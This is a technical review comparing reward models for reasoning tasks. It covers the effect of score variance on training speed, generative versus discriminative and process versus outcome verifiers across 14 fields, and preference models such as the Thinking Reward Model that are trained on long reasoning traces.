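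The size of the gaps between scores matters. For example, suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of three solutions to 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5. Reward model A ranks all three correctly, but with tiny gaps. Reward model B puts the two flawed solutions in the wrong order.

| Solution | True quality | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct derivation of x = 11 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
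| x = 11 through two errors that cancel | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| x = 7 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.1 |

In the simplest form of training, with no penalty for drifting, the push on each solution is

push = probability of the solution × (its score − the average score)

The push on the correct derivation is 1/3 × 0.01, or about 0.003, under model A and 1/3 × 0.63, or about 0.21, under model B. With the pushes on all three solutions included, the policy's true quality at first rises 45 times as fast under B, despite B's ranking error. A is the better choice for best-of-2, because two times in nine the samples will be the two flawed solutions, and B will then select x = 7.

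Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The minimum time training needs to raise the average reward by a set amount is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum is ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. This proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, and it doesn't show that such cases are typical. A fast but inaccurate reward model carries a greater risk of over-optimisation.

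B's advantage in this example is only a matter of scale, since multiplying all of A's scores by 50 would make A slightly faster than B. GRPO makes a similar adjustment by dividing the scores for each question by their standard deviation, and A would then improve true quality about 1.2 times as fast as B. Razin and colleagues still report that their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, support the theory for GRPO as well.

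In some of these experiments, a learned reward model trained the policy better than the true reward did. This could plausibly happen on reasoning problems. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, the reward from a perfect checker that gives 1 or 0 has a variance of p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for a problem the policy solves half the time, but about 0.01 for one it solves once in a hundred attempts. A reward model that gives partial credit to promising attempts could provide a much stronger signal on the harder problem, if those attempts deserve the credit.

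The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may give clearly different scores to a weak policy's answers but nearly equal scores to a stronger policy's. Razin and colleagues conclude that no ranking of reward models can hold for every policy. Before training, a developer can sample several of the policy's answers to each training problem and check how well the reward model ranks them and how much its scores differ.

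## Four reward models trained on the same solutions and tested in 14 fields

The reward models compared so far usually differ in several ways at once. For example, AceMath's outcome models and Qwen's process models learned from different solutions and started from different language models, so a gap between them can't be attributed to the type of label. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) removed most of those differences by training four reward models from the same language model on the same pool of solutions: a discriminative outcome model, a discriminative process model, a generative outcome model and a generative process model. They then tested all four in 14 fields, from law to engineering.

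None of the four is a preference reward model, so the experiment can show which kind of trace training works best, but not whether any of the four models beats a published general model such as Skywork-Reward-V2.

### The shared solutions

The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions with up to ten options each. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had already built a training set from it for a discriminative process model. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 solutions to each of 5,750 questions, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B marked the first bad step in each solution. This left 84,098 usable solutions. The outcome labels come from the answer key. Lee and colleagues tested their reward models on 2,063 other questions, using solutions written by five language models of 3 to 70 billion parameters.

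For mathematics, they trained separate reward models on PRM800K, which has human labels for each step. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was labeled correct, so even the outcome models benefited from the annotators' checks.

The two discriminative models are trained with the cross-entropy losses, one on whole solutions and the other on steps. The process model is trained on each solution up to the first wrong step, and a solution's score is the lowest of its step scores. The generative models need different training.

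### How a generative verifier learns to score

A generative verifier reads a problem and a solution, writes an assessment and ends with a verdict of "Yes" or "No". The method comes from Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*. Nobody has a large stock of correct assessments to train on, so developers have a language model write them and keep those that reach the right verdict. Lee and colleagues had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, write four assessments of every training solution. A program then discarded each one whose verdict disagreed with the label. The reward model learned to reproduce the rest word by word, with the same loss that trains ordinary language models:

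loss = −(1/L) × Σ log p(token i, given the problem, the solution and the assessment so far)

Here L is the number of tokens in the assessment.

For the generative outcome model, only the final verdict must agree with the label. For the generative process model, the assessment gives a verdict on each step, stopping at the first wrong step, and all of these verdicts must agree with the step labels. The assessment ends with an overall verdict, which is "Yes" only if every step passed.

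At test time, the score comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible verdicts:

score = p("Yes") / (p("Yes") + p("No"))

If the model finds the bad expansion in the polished but wrong attempt at 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5, it might give "Yes" a probability of 0.04 and "No" a probability of 0.76, for a score of 0.05. If it misses the error in another assessment, the score could be 0.95. The usual remedy is to have the model write several assessments and average their scores. If it finds the error in eight out of ten, the attempt scores 0.23. A correct attempt that it accepts in nine out of ten would score 0.86.

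Zhang and colleagues pointed out that filtering by verdict lets many poor assessments through, because a model that guesses "Yes" or "No" at random is right half the time. They therefore showed the model writing the assessments a reference solution, which makes errors easier to find, and left that solution out when training the verifier. The step-by-step filter is much harder to pass by luck, but it throws away more data.

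### Earlier evidence for writing an assessment

Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers on GSM8K's grade-school problems and used them to choose among 32 solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in four harder or broader parts of MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro.

| Subject | No selection | Discriminative | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
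| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The generative verifier's lead grows as problems get further from grade-school mathematics, but it is never large. On the MATH competition problems, it needed 5 candidates to match what the discriminative model achieved with 32. Most of the benefit came from the written assessment. A version that answered "Yes" or "No" without writing one did about as well as the discriminative model or slightly better.

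The generative verifier had two advantages in this comparison. Its score for each solution was an average of 32 assessments, though on college mathematics it beat the discriminative model with just one. It was also trained to write correct solutions as well as judge them, which improved its judgments.

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a generative process model on only 1,000 assessments, which drew on about 8,000 of PRM800K's step labels. They compared it with a discriminative model built on the same language model and trained on all 712,000 labels in the training set. The generative model still scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench. It also led by 8 points on graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5 points on programming problems, although both models had trained only on mathematics. These two test sets have only 86 questions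 and 200 problems, so the leads amount to about seven questions and nine problems.

The reasoning models needed training to give reliable verdicts. When Khalifa and colleagues prompted the same models to judge without training them, some outputs contained no verdict because the model looped, ran out of space or began solving the problem from scratch. Changing a few words of the instructions could change the score by 3 to 4 points.

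### Mathematics and the 14 fields

In mathematics, Lee and colleagues reproduced the expected ranking. The discriminative process model chose better answers than the discriminative outcome model, which did worse than majority voting when built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Both generative models beat both discriminative ones. The generative outcome model did slightly better than the generative process model.

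The ranking changed in the 14-field test. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when each reward model, built on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, chose among 16 solutions. The oracle score is again the highest that any selector could reach.

| Policy | Majority vote | Discriminative outcome | Discriminative process | Generative process | Generative outcome | Oracle |
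|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 62.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 90.2 |
| Average | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 69.2 | 83.5 |

The generative outcome model came first with every policy. On average it closed about 40% of the gap between voting and the oracle, while the other three closed about a quarter. Lee and colleagues report that it had no notable weakness in any field. The same pattern held when they built the reward models on two other language models of 8 billion parameters. The generative outcome model also came first on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that the reward models hadn't been trained on.

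The two discriminative models tied, so the step labels did not improve the final choice. Averaged over the five policies, the generative process model trailed the discriminative outcome model by 1.6 points with four candidates, 1.1 with eight and only 0.1 with 16. Lee and colleagues call the generative process model uncompetitive, but that description doesn't fit the result with 16 candidates. The model has clearly lost the lead over discriminative models that it had in mathematics.

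The generative outcome model may do better partly because it answers the questions itself. A verifier built on a reasoning model can work out the right option and check whether the solution chose it, without finding any particular error. This would be a legitimate way to choose answers, but it would help less when the verifier can't solve the problem. The study doesn't compare the verifier's verdicts with its own answers to the questions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

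Writing assessments takes time. With ten assessments per solution, the generative outcome model took 0.057 seconds to score each solution and the generative process model took 0.031, compared with 0.0005 for the discriminative models. The generative outcome model, which performed best, therefore took over 100 times as long as the discriminative models. But it did better with eight candidates (67.3%) than the discriminative outcome model did with 16 (65.6%), so it can save computation overall when generating solutions takes a lot of it. Lee and colleagues recommend the generative outcome model for mixed subjects and long solutions, and discriminative models when time or computing power is short.

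### Do step errors compound?

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor showing of process models outside mathematics. One is that mistakes about individual steps accumulate. Suppose a process model wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, its mistakes are independent, and one rejected step is enough to reject the solution. The chance that a correct solution of T steps passes is

P(pass) = 0.98^T

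This is 82% for ten steps and 13% for 100. A model that gives one verdict on the whole solution does not accumulate these small risks from step to step.

More candidates make up for some of these false alarms. If eight of the 16 candidates are correct solutions of 100 steps each, there is still a 68% chance that at least one passes. This may be why the generative process model caught up as the number of candidates rose.

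The paper also proves a more general result. It treats a solution's score as the product of its step scores, so the logarithm of the score is a sum and the errors in the step scores add up. Let σ² be the average variance of these errors. Errors in steps up to k apart may partly cancel, with a covariance no lower than −ρ. Then

expected squared error of the log score ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T

If the errors are independent, the lower bound is σ²T, because the variance of a sum of independent errors is the sum of their variances. The bound on the squared error is then ten times as high for 100 steps as for ten, and the bound on the typical error is about three times as high.

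For outcome models, the paper proves an upper bound that doesn't depend on length. But the proof assumes that the variance of an outcome model's error doesn't grow with length, which is much of what needed to be shown. A model could easily make more mistakes about a solution of 100 steps than about one of ten, even when it gives a single verdict. The proofs also multiply the step scores, while the experiments use the lowest step score for the discriminative model and the overall verdict for the generative one.

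The measurements support the explanation better for the generative process model than for the discriminative one. As solutions got longer, both process models became much less accurate relative to the outcome models at telling right answers from wrong ones. Lee and colleagues also correlated the average solution length in each field with how much each reward model improved on voting. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative process model, −0.06 for the discriminative process model, 0.40 for the generative outcome model and 0.32 for the discriminative outcome model. With only 14 fields, correlations between about −0.5 and 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

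Compounding is unlikely to explain why the discriminative process model failed to beat the outcome model. If it were the main problem, averaging the step scores should work better than taking their minimum or product, because the average doesn't fall merely because a solution is longer. But averaging did worse. Across the five policies, the model's mean score was 65.4% with the minimum, 65.2% with the product, 64.5% with the last step's score and 64.1% with the average. The solutions were also fairly short. The training set has fewer than six labelled steps per solution, not counting the steps after an error, and a correct six-step solution would still pass 89% of the time with a 2% false-alarm rate per step. Compounding should be more serious for newer reasoning models, which write far longer traces.

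### Solutions that recover from an error

Longer solutions also give the policy more chances to make a mistake and correct it, and a process model trained only up to the first error may reject the solution despite the correction. Lee and colleagues tested this on the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. The process models did particularly badly and got worse with size, while the outcome models improved.

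The test counts all of these solutions as correct, so a reward model can lose points only by rejecting them, and one that accepted everything would get a perfect score. The share also matches the 521 ProcessBench solutions that the Qwen team used for the opposite purpose, to test whether reward models detect flawed working behind a right answer. Some of the solutions may contain a real correction, but in others two errors may cancel out.

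When Lee and colleagues replaced every step except the last with steps from other solutions, the outcome models' scores dropped sharply, and the larger models' scores dropped more. The outcome models must therefore have used the working rather than simply recognising familiar answers, though this doesn't show that they could tell a genuine correction from a lucky mistake.

### Noisy labels and lost training data

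The other proposed explanation is that step labels outside mathematics are unreliable. Zeng and colleagues checked 90 of the labelled solutions by hand. They agreed with 83% of the no-error labels and 70% of the error labels, and estimated that about 75% of the solutions in the set are labelled correctly. The Llama model that wrote the labels was given the correct answer and detailed definitions of good and bad steps. Without these, agreement on the no-error labels fell to 7%.

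To measure the effect of bad labels, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of PRM800K's step labels and retrained the process models. The discriminative process model was highly sensitive to this noise, while the generative process model was much less sensitive. The introduction to the paper's first version names the discriminative outcome model as the sensitive one, apparently by mistake, since the body of that version and the introduction to the current version both name the discriminative process model.

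Noise probably did some harm, but it can't easily explain why step labels helped in mathematics and not elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues cite an estimate that PRM800K's labels are only about 80% accurate, not much better than the 75% for their own labels. Random flips also differ from a language model's mistakes, which may follow a pattern that the reward model can learn. In a more direct test, Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash relabel the steps, and its output was usable for about 60% of the labels. After relabeling, the discriminative process model's accuracy with 16 candidates rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, but it didn't improve with two or four.

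Since the generative process model tolerated random noise, Lee and colleagues looked for another cause and found one in the filter. The filter keeps an assessment of a correct solution only if every step is judged correct. If QwQ-32B agrees with each label 95% of the time, independently, its assessment of a six-step solution survives 74% of the time and that of a 20-step solution 36%. The filter therefore removes long solutions from the training set more often than short ones. It kept 51% of the assessments for the generative outcome model but 28% of those for the generative process model (13.5% in engineering). Although both models started from the same pool of solutions, the outcome model was trained on 171,780 assessments and the process model on 94,156.

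The team measured the shift with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one distribution must move to match another. The distance between the length distributions of the training and test solutions was 0.2 before filtering, 0.5 after the outcome filter and 3.1 after the step filter. Fields with a larger shift tended to gain less from the generative process model (correlation −0.63). But a filter that removes long solutions probably causes the largest shift in the fields with the longest solutions, so this correlation and the earlier one with length may have the same cause.

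Loosening the filter gives a better test. When Lee and colleagues stopped requiring an exact match on where the first error was, the share of assessments kept rose from 28% to 45.5% and the distance fell by about a third. With Llama-3.1-8B's solutions, the model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%, compared with 70.0% for the generative outcome model. The lost data can therefore explain only part of the gap, unless the remaining shift causes most of the loss in accuracy.

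Khalifa and colleagues found the opposite effect of filtering in mathematics. Their generative process model trained on 65,000 assessments that matched the step labels did substantially better than one trained on 128,000 that matched only the outcome. However, they had human labels, both models gave verdicts step by step, and the test was a search that scores unfinished solutions, for which judging individual steps matters more. The two studies are compatible if step labels are worth using when they are accurate and the task requires judging partial work, while outcome labels are safer for ranking finished answers in other fields.

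Lee and colleagues trained all four models on fixed examples, without reinforcement learning. The generative model that did so well on ProcessBench with only whole-solution labels was trained with reinforcement learning, so a generative outcome model may be capable of more than this comparison shows.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Most published process models were trained only on mathematics, so their usefulness in other fields depends on whether they also score reasoning accurately there. Zeng and colleagues tested this with weighted voting. The table shows the accuracy of plain voting over 16 solutions and the change, in points, when two mathematics-trained process models supply the weights.

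| Field | Plain voting (%) | With Math-Shepherd | With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Psychology | 61.6 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

The models helped in physics and chemistry, where solutions contain calculations, but hardly at all in the other fields. Each field has at most 150 test questions, so changes of less than a point mean very little.

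Code seems close enough to mathematics for training on mathematics to carry over. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained one process model on mathematics and another on code, both from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B, and used each to choose among candidate programs. These are the average scores on four coding benchmarks.

| Policy | No selection | Majority vote | Mathematics-trained | Code-trained |
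|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematics-trained model was slightly ahead with all three policies. Its labels may have been better. They came from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd and had passed a filter that required several language models to agree, while a language model labelled the code. Khalifa and colleagues got a worse result with Qwen's 7B process model, which struggled to choose programs. That model started from a small language model specialised in mathematics, while Chen and colleagues started from a general one ten times its size, which probably knew much more about code.

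When Zeng and colleagues trained on all 14 fields, a reward model built on Qwen's mathematics model did worse than one built on Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute this to the Qwen model's weaker general knowledge. They had first trained the Llama version, called VersaPRM, on PRM800K, which improved its results in mathematics without worsening them in other fields. In law, VersaPRM raised accuracy 7.9 points above plain voting, compared with 1.3 points for Qwen's process model. It also helped slightly with law answers by DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger policy than the one whose solutions it had trained on.

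VersaPRM could have improved just because it got used to multiple-choice questions. To check, Zeng and colleagues trained one model on only the mathematics part of their data and another on a random sample of the same size from all the fields. The model trained on the mixed sample did better outside mathematics and slightly better in mathematics, so variety helped even though it meant fewer mathematics examples.

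Lee and colleagues found that discriminative models depend on this variety much more than generative ones. When they trained a separate reward model for each field instead of one on all 14, both discriminative types lost a lot of accuracy, while the generative types lost little and improved in some fields. The generative models also did much better than the discriminative ones on medical and legal exams from outside MMLU-Pro. A developer with labelled solutions in only one specialised field therefore has good reason to train a generative outcome model, if the extra running cost is acceptable.

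## Preferences over long reasoning traces: the Thinking Reward Model

Current reasoning models write far longer solutions than those in the 14-field experiment. Before giving a short reply, they write a long reasoning trace in which they try approaches, abandon some and check results. General preference models were trained on finished replies, and most process models were trained on short, tidy solutions, so neither kind has had much training on such traces. The Thinking Reward Model, released in February 2026, is trained on pairwise preferences, as general preference models are, but each pair consists of reasoning traces.

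### Traces that correct themselves

Suppose a model works on 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 in four steps.

1. It expands the bracket to get 3x − 2 = 2x + 5.
2. It concludes that x = 7.
3. It substitutes 7 into the original equation, gets 15 on the left and 19 on the right, and decides that the expansion was wrong.
4. It expands again to get 3x − 6 = 2x + 5 and concludes that x = 11.

The reasoning ends up sound, but a process model that scores a solution by its worst step will give the whole trace step 1's score.

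In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They collected two sets of solutions with correct final answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the model made a mistake and later fixed it. Their test is cleaner than that of Lee and colleagues, whose flawed solutions may have included some with errors that cancelled out. The first two columns of figures show how often each process model recognised a solution as correct. The other two come from a separate test of individual steps.

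| Reward model | No errors (%) | Error later fixed (%) | Correct steps accepted (%) | Accepted steps that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98 | 88 | 97.2 | 63.4 |
| Skywork-o1 7B | 93 | 59 | 35.1 | 93.6 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 79 | 27 | 37.6 | 86.3 |

All three models did worse on solutions that contained a repair. The scores of Qwen's model fell the least, but that may be because it accepts steps too readily. More than a third of the steps it accepted were wrong, and a model that accepted everything would score 100% in the first two columns.

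Yang and colleagues changed the labels to fix the problem. They label a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach. The four steps above would be labeled 0, 0, 1, 1. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) proposes removing whatever the model has retracted and judging only the derivation that remains, so steps 1 and 2 would no longer count.

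Yang and colleagues had a language model label their training data according to their rules, then compared these labels with Monte Carlo labels on the same solutions. Using the rule-based labels instead of Monte Carlo labels raised best-of-64 accuracy from 76.0% to 78.6% when a Qwen model wrote the candidates, and from 43.6% to 51.8% when a Llama model did. Monte Carlo labels seem poorly suited to long traces. When two language models each continued the same solutions to produce these labels, the labels matched on only 79% of the steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer.

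These experiments didn't include a general preference model. The concern about those models is an inference from their training data, in which a good answer is usually a polished reply. A model that learned to reward polish may well score a trace lower for its false starts, even if the reasoning later corrects them.

### ReasonFlux-PRM: scoring each step of the draft

Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, kept the process model's step scores but trained on thinking traces, mostly by DeepSeek-R1, together with the final response that followed each one. The target score for a step has three parts:

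- Alignment measures how close the step is in meaning to the matching step of the final response.
- Quality is GPT-4o's judgement of whether the step is sound and makes progress.
- Coherence measures how much closer the step is to the one before it than to steps from unrelated traces.

The formula gives the most weight to the highest of the three scores. A step that scores 0.9 for alignment, 0.1 for quality and 0.5 for coherence gets 0.60 overall, although the plain average is 0.50. A false step can therefore get a middling score if it stays on topic. The alignment score also assumes that the draft and the response have the same number of steps, which is unlikely if the draft contains abandoned attempts.

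Another training target covers the whole trace. GPT-4o summarises the trace's strategy as a template, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model tries five times to solve the problem by following the template, and the target is the fraction of attempts that succeed. At test time, the reward model adds a weighted whole-trace score to the average of its step scores. Because it averages the step scores, a mistake retracted later in the trace lowers the overall score but does not determine it.

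Zou and colleagues used several process models to choose 1,000 training traces from a large pool, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each selection. The table gives the percentage of problems that the fine-tuned model solved.

| Who or what chose the traces | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.7 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 13.3 | 67.8 | 33.3 |
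| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 26.7 | 73.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 33.3 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| The same 72B model, reading only final responses | 36.7 | 77.8 | 40.9 |
| People | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 40.0 | 84.8 | 47.5 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that older process models score final responses better than they score drafts. The two rows for the 72B model are weak evidence for this because they differ by only one AIME problem, four MATH500 problems and three GPQA questions. ReasonFlux-PRM's lead is larger but hard to interpret, because the paper describes the pool in one place as 59,000 traces by Google's Gemini and in another as 114,000 traces mostly by DeepSeek-R1. ReasonFlux-PRM may therefore have had better material to choose from.

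The model also helped in reinforcement learning. With rewards from a rule-based checker alone, a Qwen2.5-7B policy reached 73.6% on MATH500. It reached 74.8% when Qwen's 7B process model supplied part of the reward, and 77.2% with ReasonFlux-PRM.

### How the Thinking Reward Model gets its labels

A judge may find it easier to compare two long traces than to score every step consistently. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore train the Thinking Reward Model on comparisons of whole traces. They define a trace's quality by four questions.

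| | Soundness | Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Overall structure | Does the argument hold together and stay on the problem? | Does the trace avoid needless branches and repeated checks? |
| Individual steps | Are the calculations and inferences valid? | Do the steps avoid filler and repetition? |

DeepSeek-V3.2, a large general language model, does the judging. The process has four stages.

1. A program splits each trace at blank lines. It then joins the fragments into longer steps, using words that often open a new step, such as "so", "but" and "therefore", to decide where each one begins.
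2. The judge takes the steps in order and decides whether each one continues from the last step, goes back to an earlier one or combines several branches. It sees only the current branch and the ends of the others, which keeps the prompt short. The result is a graph whose arrows always run from earlier steps to later ones. A program then merges each unbranched run of steps into one node.
3. The team prepares two shorter versions of the trace. One is an outline that summarises every node in a sentence and notes its place in the graph. The other is the full text of the nodes that lead to the final answer, without the side branches.
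4. The judge compares two traces on the four questions, using the outlines for structure and the full text for steps, and then weighs its four verdicts to reach an overall preference. It does this three times with the traces in each order. The team keeps the pair only if the verdicts are consistent and not a tie.

In the four-step trace above, the judge would probably place steps 1 to 3 on one branch and step 4 on another. The branch that leads to x = 11 would contain no error, but the outline would still show the detour. A trace that expanded the bracket correctly the first time should win the comparison because it is more efficient, though both reach the right answer.

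Zhang and colleagues give a real example of two traces for a 2024 AIME problem with three equations in x, y and z. Both traces reach the correct answer, 33, but one first multiplies the equations together, wrongly cancels xyz, and gets the contradiction 1 = 2^(13/12). It then starts again with a better method.

For training, the team had seven models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-Distill and GPT-OSS families write four traces each for 64,000 problems in mathematics and science. They kept only traces with correct final answers because, in early trials that included wrong answers, the judge sometimes had to choose between a careful trace with one small mistake and a careless one that happened to be right. Correctness could then outweigh the qualities they wanted to measure.

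This left 103,000 training pairs, which cost about five cents each. The reward model is a discriminative model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. It has the same form as a general preference model but is trained on reasoning traces.

### Agreement with the judge

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 1,497 comparisons that weren't in its training data. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with the label, with ties counted as failures.

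| Evaluator | Kind | Ties | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | process | 0 | 46.3 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | process | 0 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without the graph | prompted judge | 232 | 78.6 |
| Thinking Reward Model 8B | trace preferences | 0 | 88.6 |

The Thinking Reward Model had an advantage because the same judge labelled its training pairs and the test pairs. Qwen's process model did no better than guessing, but it was not trained for this task. Both traces in a pair reach the right answer, and one may be better only because it is more concise.

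The result for DeepSeek-V3.2 suggests that the graph reveals differences between traces that the model can miss in the raw text. When it read the raw traces, it called a tie on 15% of the pairs, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to differences in organisation that are hard to see in that form. When it picked a winner, it agreed with the label 93% of the time, which is unsurprising because it had also produced the labels.

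The comparison includes no general preference model. The 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 would be a natural candidate, since it is also built on a Llama model and has the same form. Comparing it with the Thinking Reward Model would come close to isolating the effect of training on traces instead of general preferences.

### Choosing right answers without having seen wrong ones

The Thinking Reward Model helps select correct answers, even though its training data contained no wrong ones. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B solved 44.7% of the problems with one attempt and 64.0% when the reward model chose among 16 attempts. The reward model received only the draft, while the two process models in the comparison also received the final response. Zhang and colleagues report these results for larger policies on the 2025 AIME.

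| Policy | One attempt | Best of 16, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Best of 16, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | Best of 16, Thinking Reward Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.0 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.3 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 78.7 |

The gains are smaller here mainly because there was less room to improve. The reward model eliminated about a third of GPT-OSS-120B's wrong answers and a quarter of Qwen3-235B's, compared with 35% for Qwen3-8B. For each policy, it beat the better process model by only three answers out of 150 (30 problems, five runs).

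This is partly because a trace can contain errors and still end in the right answer. The judge's instructions were to penalise bad arithmetic, contradictions and unsupported claims, so the reward model learned from mistakes that didn't spoil the answer. Wrong answers and untidy reasoning also tend to occur together, since a policy that can't solve a problem is more likely to restart, repeat itself or skip a difficult step.

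A small calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time, and that 60% of its right traces are tidy but only 20% of its wrong ones. If the reward model always picks a tidy trace, the chance that the answer is right rises from 50% to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%

More attempts can't raise accuracy above 75%, because the reward model can't distinguish tidy correct traces from tidy incorrect ones. Extra attempts wouldn't help a policy that makes the same confident mistake in all of them.

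Independent evidence supports the link between tidiness and correctness. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) studied ten reasoning models on mathematics and science problems. The share of steps in abandoned branches predicted correctness better than the length of the trace or the amount of rechecking did. Choosing the candidate with the smallest share also raised accuracy the most, and it required no correctness labels. Abandoned branches seem to cause errors as well as predict them, since deleting them from a trace significantly improved accuracy.

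Preferring traces with less rechecking could discourage useful corrections, like the one in step 3 of the example. But *First Try Matters* (2025) found that training on traces with a lot of reflection helps by making the first attempt more accurate, not by teaching models to fix errors.

The Thinking Reward Model's gain may come partly from simply scoring short traces higher. Half of its criteria reward efficiency, and *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* found that longer traces tend to be less accurate. Zhang and colleagues don't compare their model with a rule that picks the shortest trace, so they can't rule this out. They also don't report results for majority voting, which could be a strong baseline.

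### Rewarding good traces in training

In reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues combine the model with a checker of final answers:

reward = c × (0.8 + 0.2q)

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the reward model's score mapped to the range from 0 to 1. A right answer gets a reward between 0.8 and 1, and a wrong one gets 0 however high q is. ReasonFlux-PRM's own formula is instead a weighted sum of the two signals, so a wrong answer with highly rated steps can still get a reward.

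The table shows average accuracy on five science and general reasoning tests and five mathematics tests. The team used the same formula with both reward models to make the comparison fair.

| Policy and tests | Before training | Checker only | With ReasonFlux-PRM | With Thinking Reward Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, science and general | 10.4 | 17.3 | 17.5 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 14.6 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 35.7 |
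| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science and general | 20.3 | 27.9 | 30.1 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 34.5 | 44.0 | 44.5 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science and general | 22.2 | 27.9 | 29.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 16.3 | 20.4 | 23.2 | 24.2 |

Adding the Thinking Reward Model to the checker raised scores by 2.0 to 3.9 points over the checker alone and took about 11% more computing time. Most of the improvement over the untrained policy came from the checker. ReasonFlux-PRM scored 1.0 to 2.4 points lower than the Thinking Reward Model, but this doesn't show that comparing traces works better than scoring steps, because the two reward models also differ in their starting model, judge and amount of data.

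The extra signal is most useful when a policy gets every attempt at a problem right. A checker alone would give all the attempts the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing, but the combined reward is still higher for better traces. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which cancels out the 0.2 weight when every attempt is correct, so a larger weight wouldn't strengthen the push towards better traces.

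Strictly speaking, the combined reward changes the set of optimal policies, although Zhang and colleagues offer a proof that it doesn't. The checker gives all right answers the same score, but the combined reward can score them differently depending on their traces. It can even favour a less accurate policy. A policy that is always right but has the worst possible traces would earn 0.80 on average, while one that is right 90% of the time with ideal traces would earn 0.90.

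The risk grows with the weight on trace quality. When the team raised this weight from 0.2 to 0.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the averages fell to 28.1% and 43.8%, about the same as with the checker alone.

### Reliance on a single judge

DeepSeek-V3.2 verified the answers, built the graphs and compared the traces, so any bias it has could affect every label. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues had three human experts and three other language models judge 400 of the pairs. Leaving out ties, the human experts agreed with the labels 90.0% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 89.8% and GPT-5.4 93.0%.

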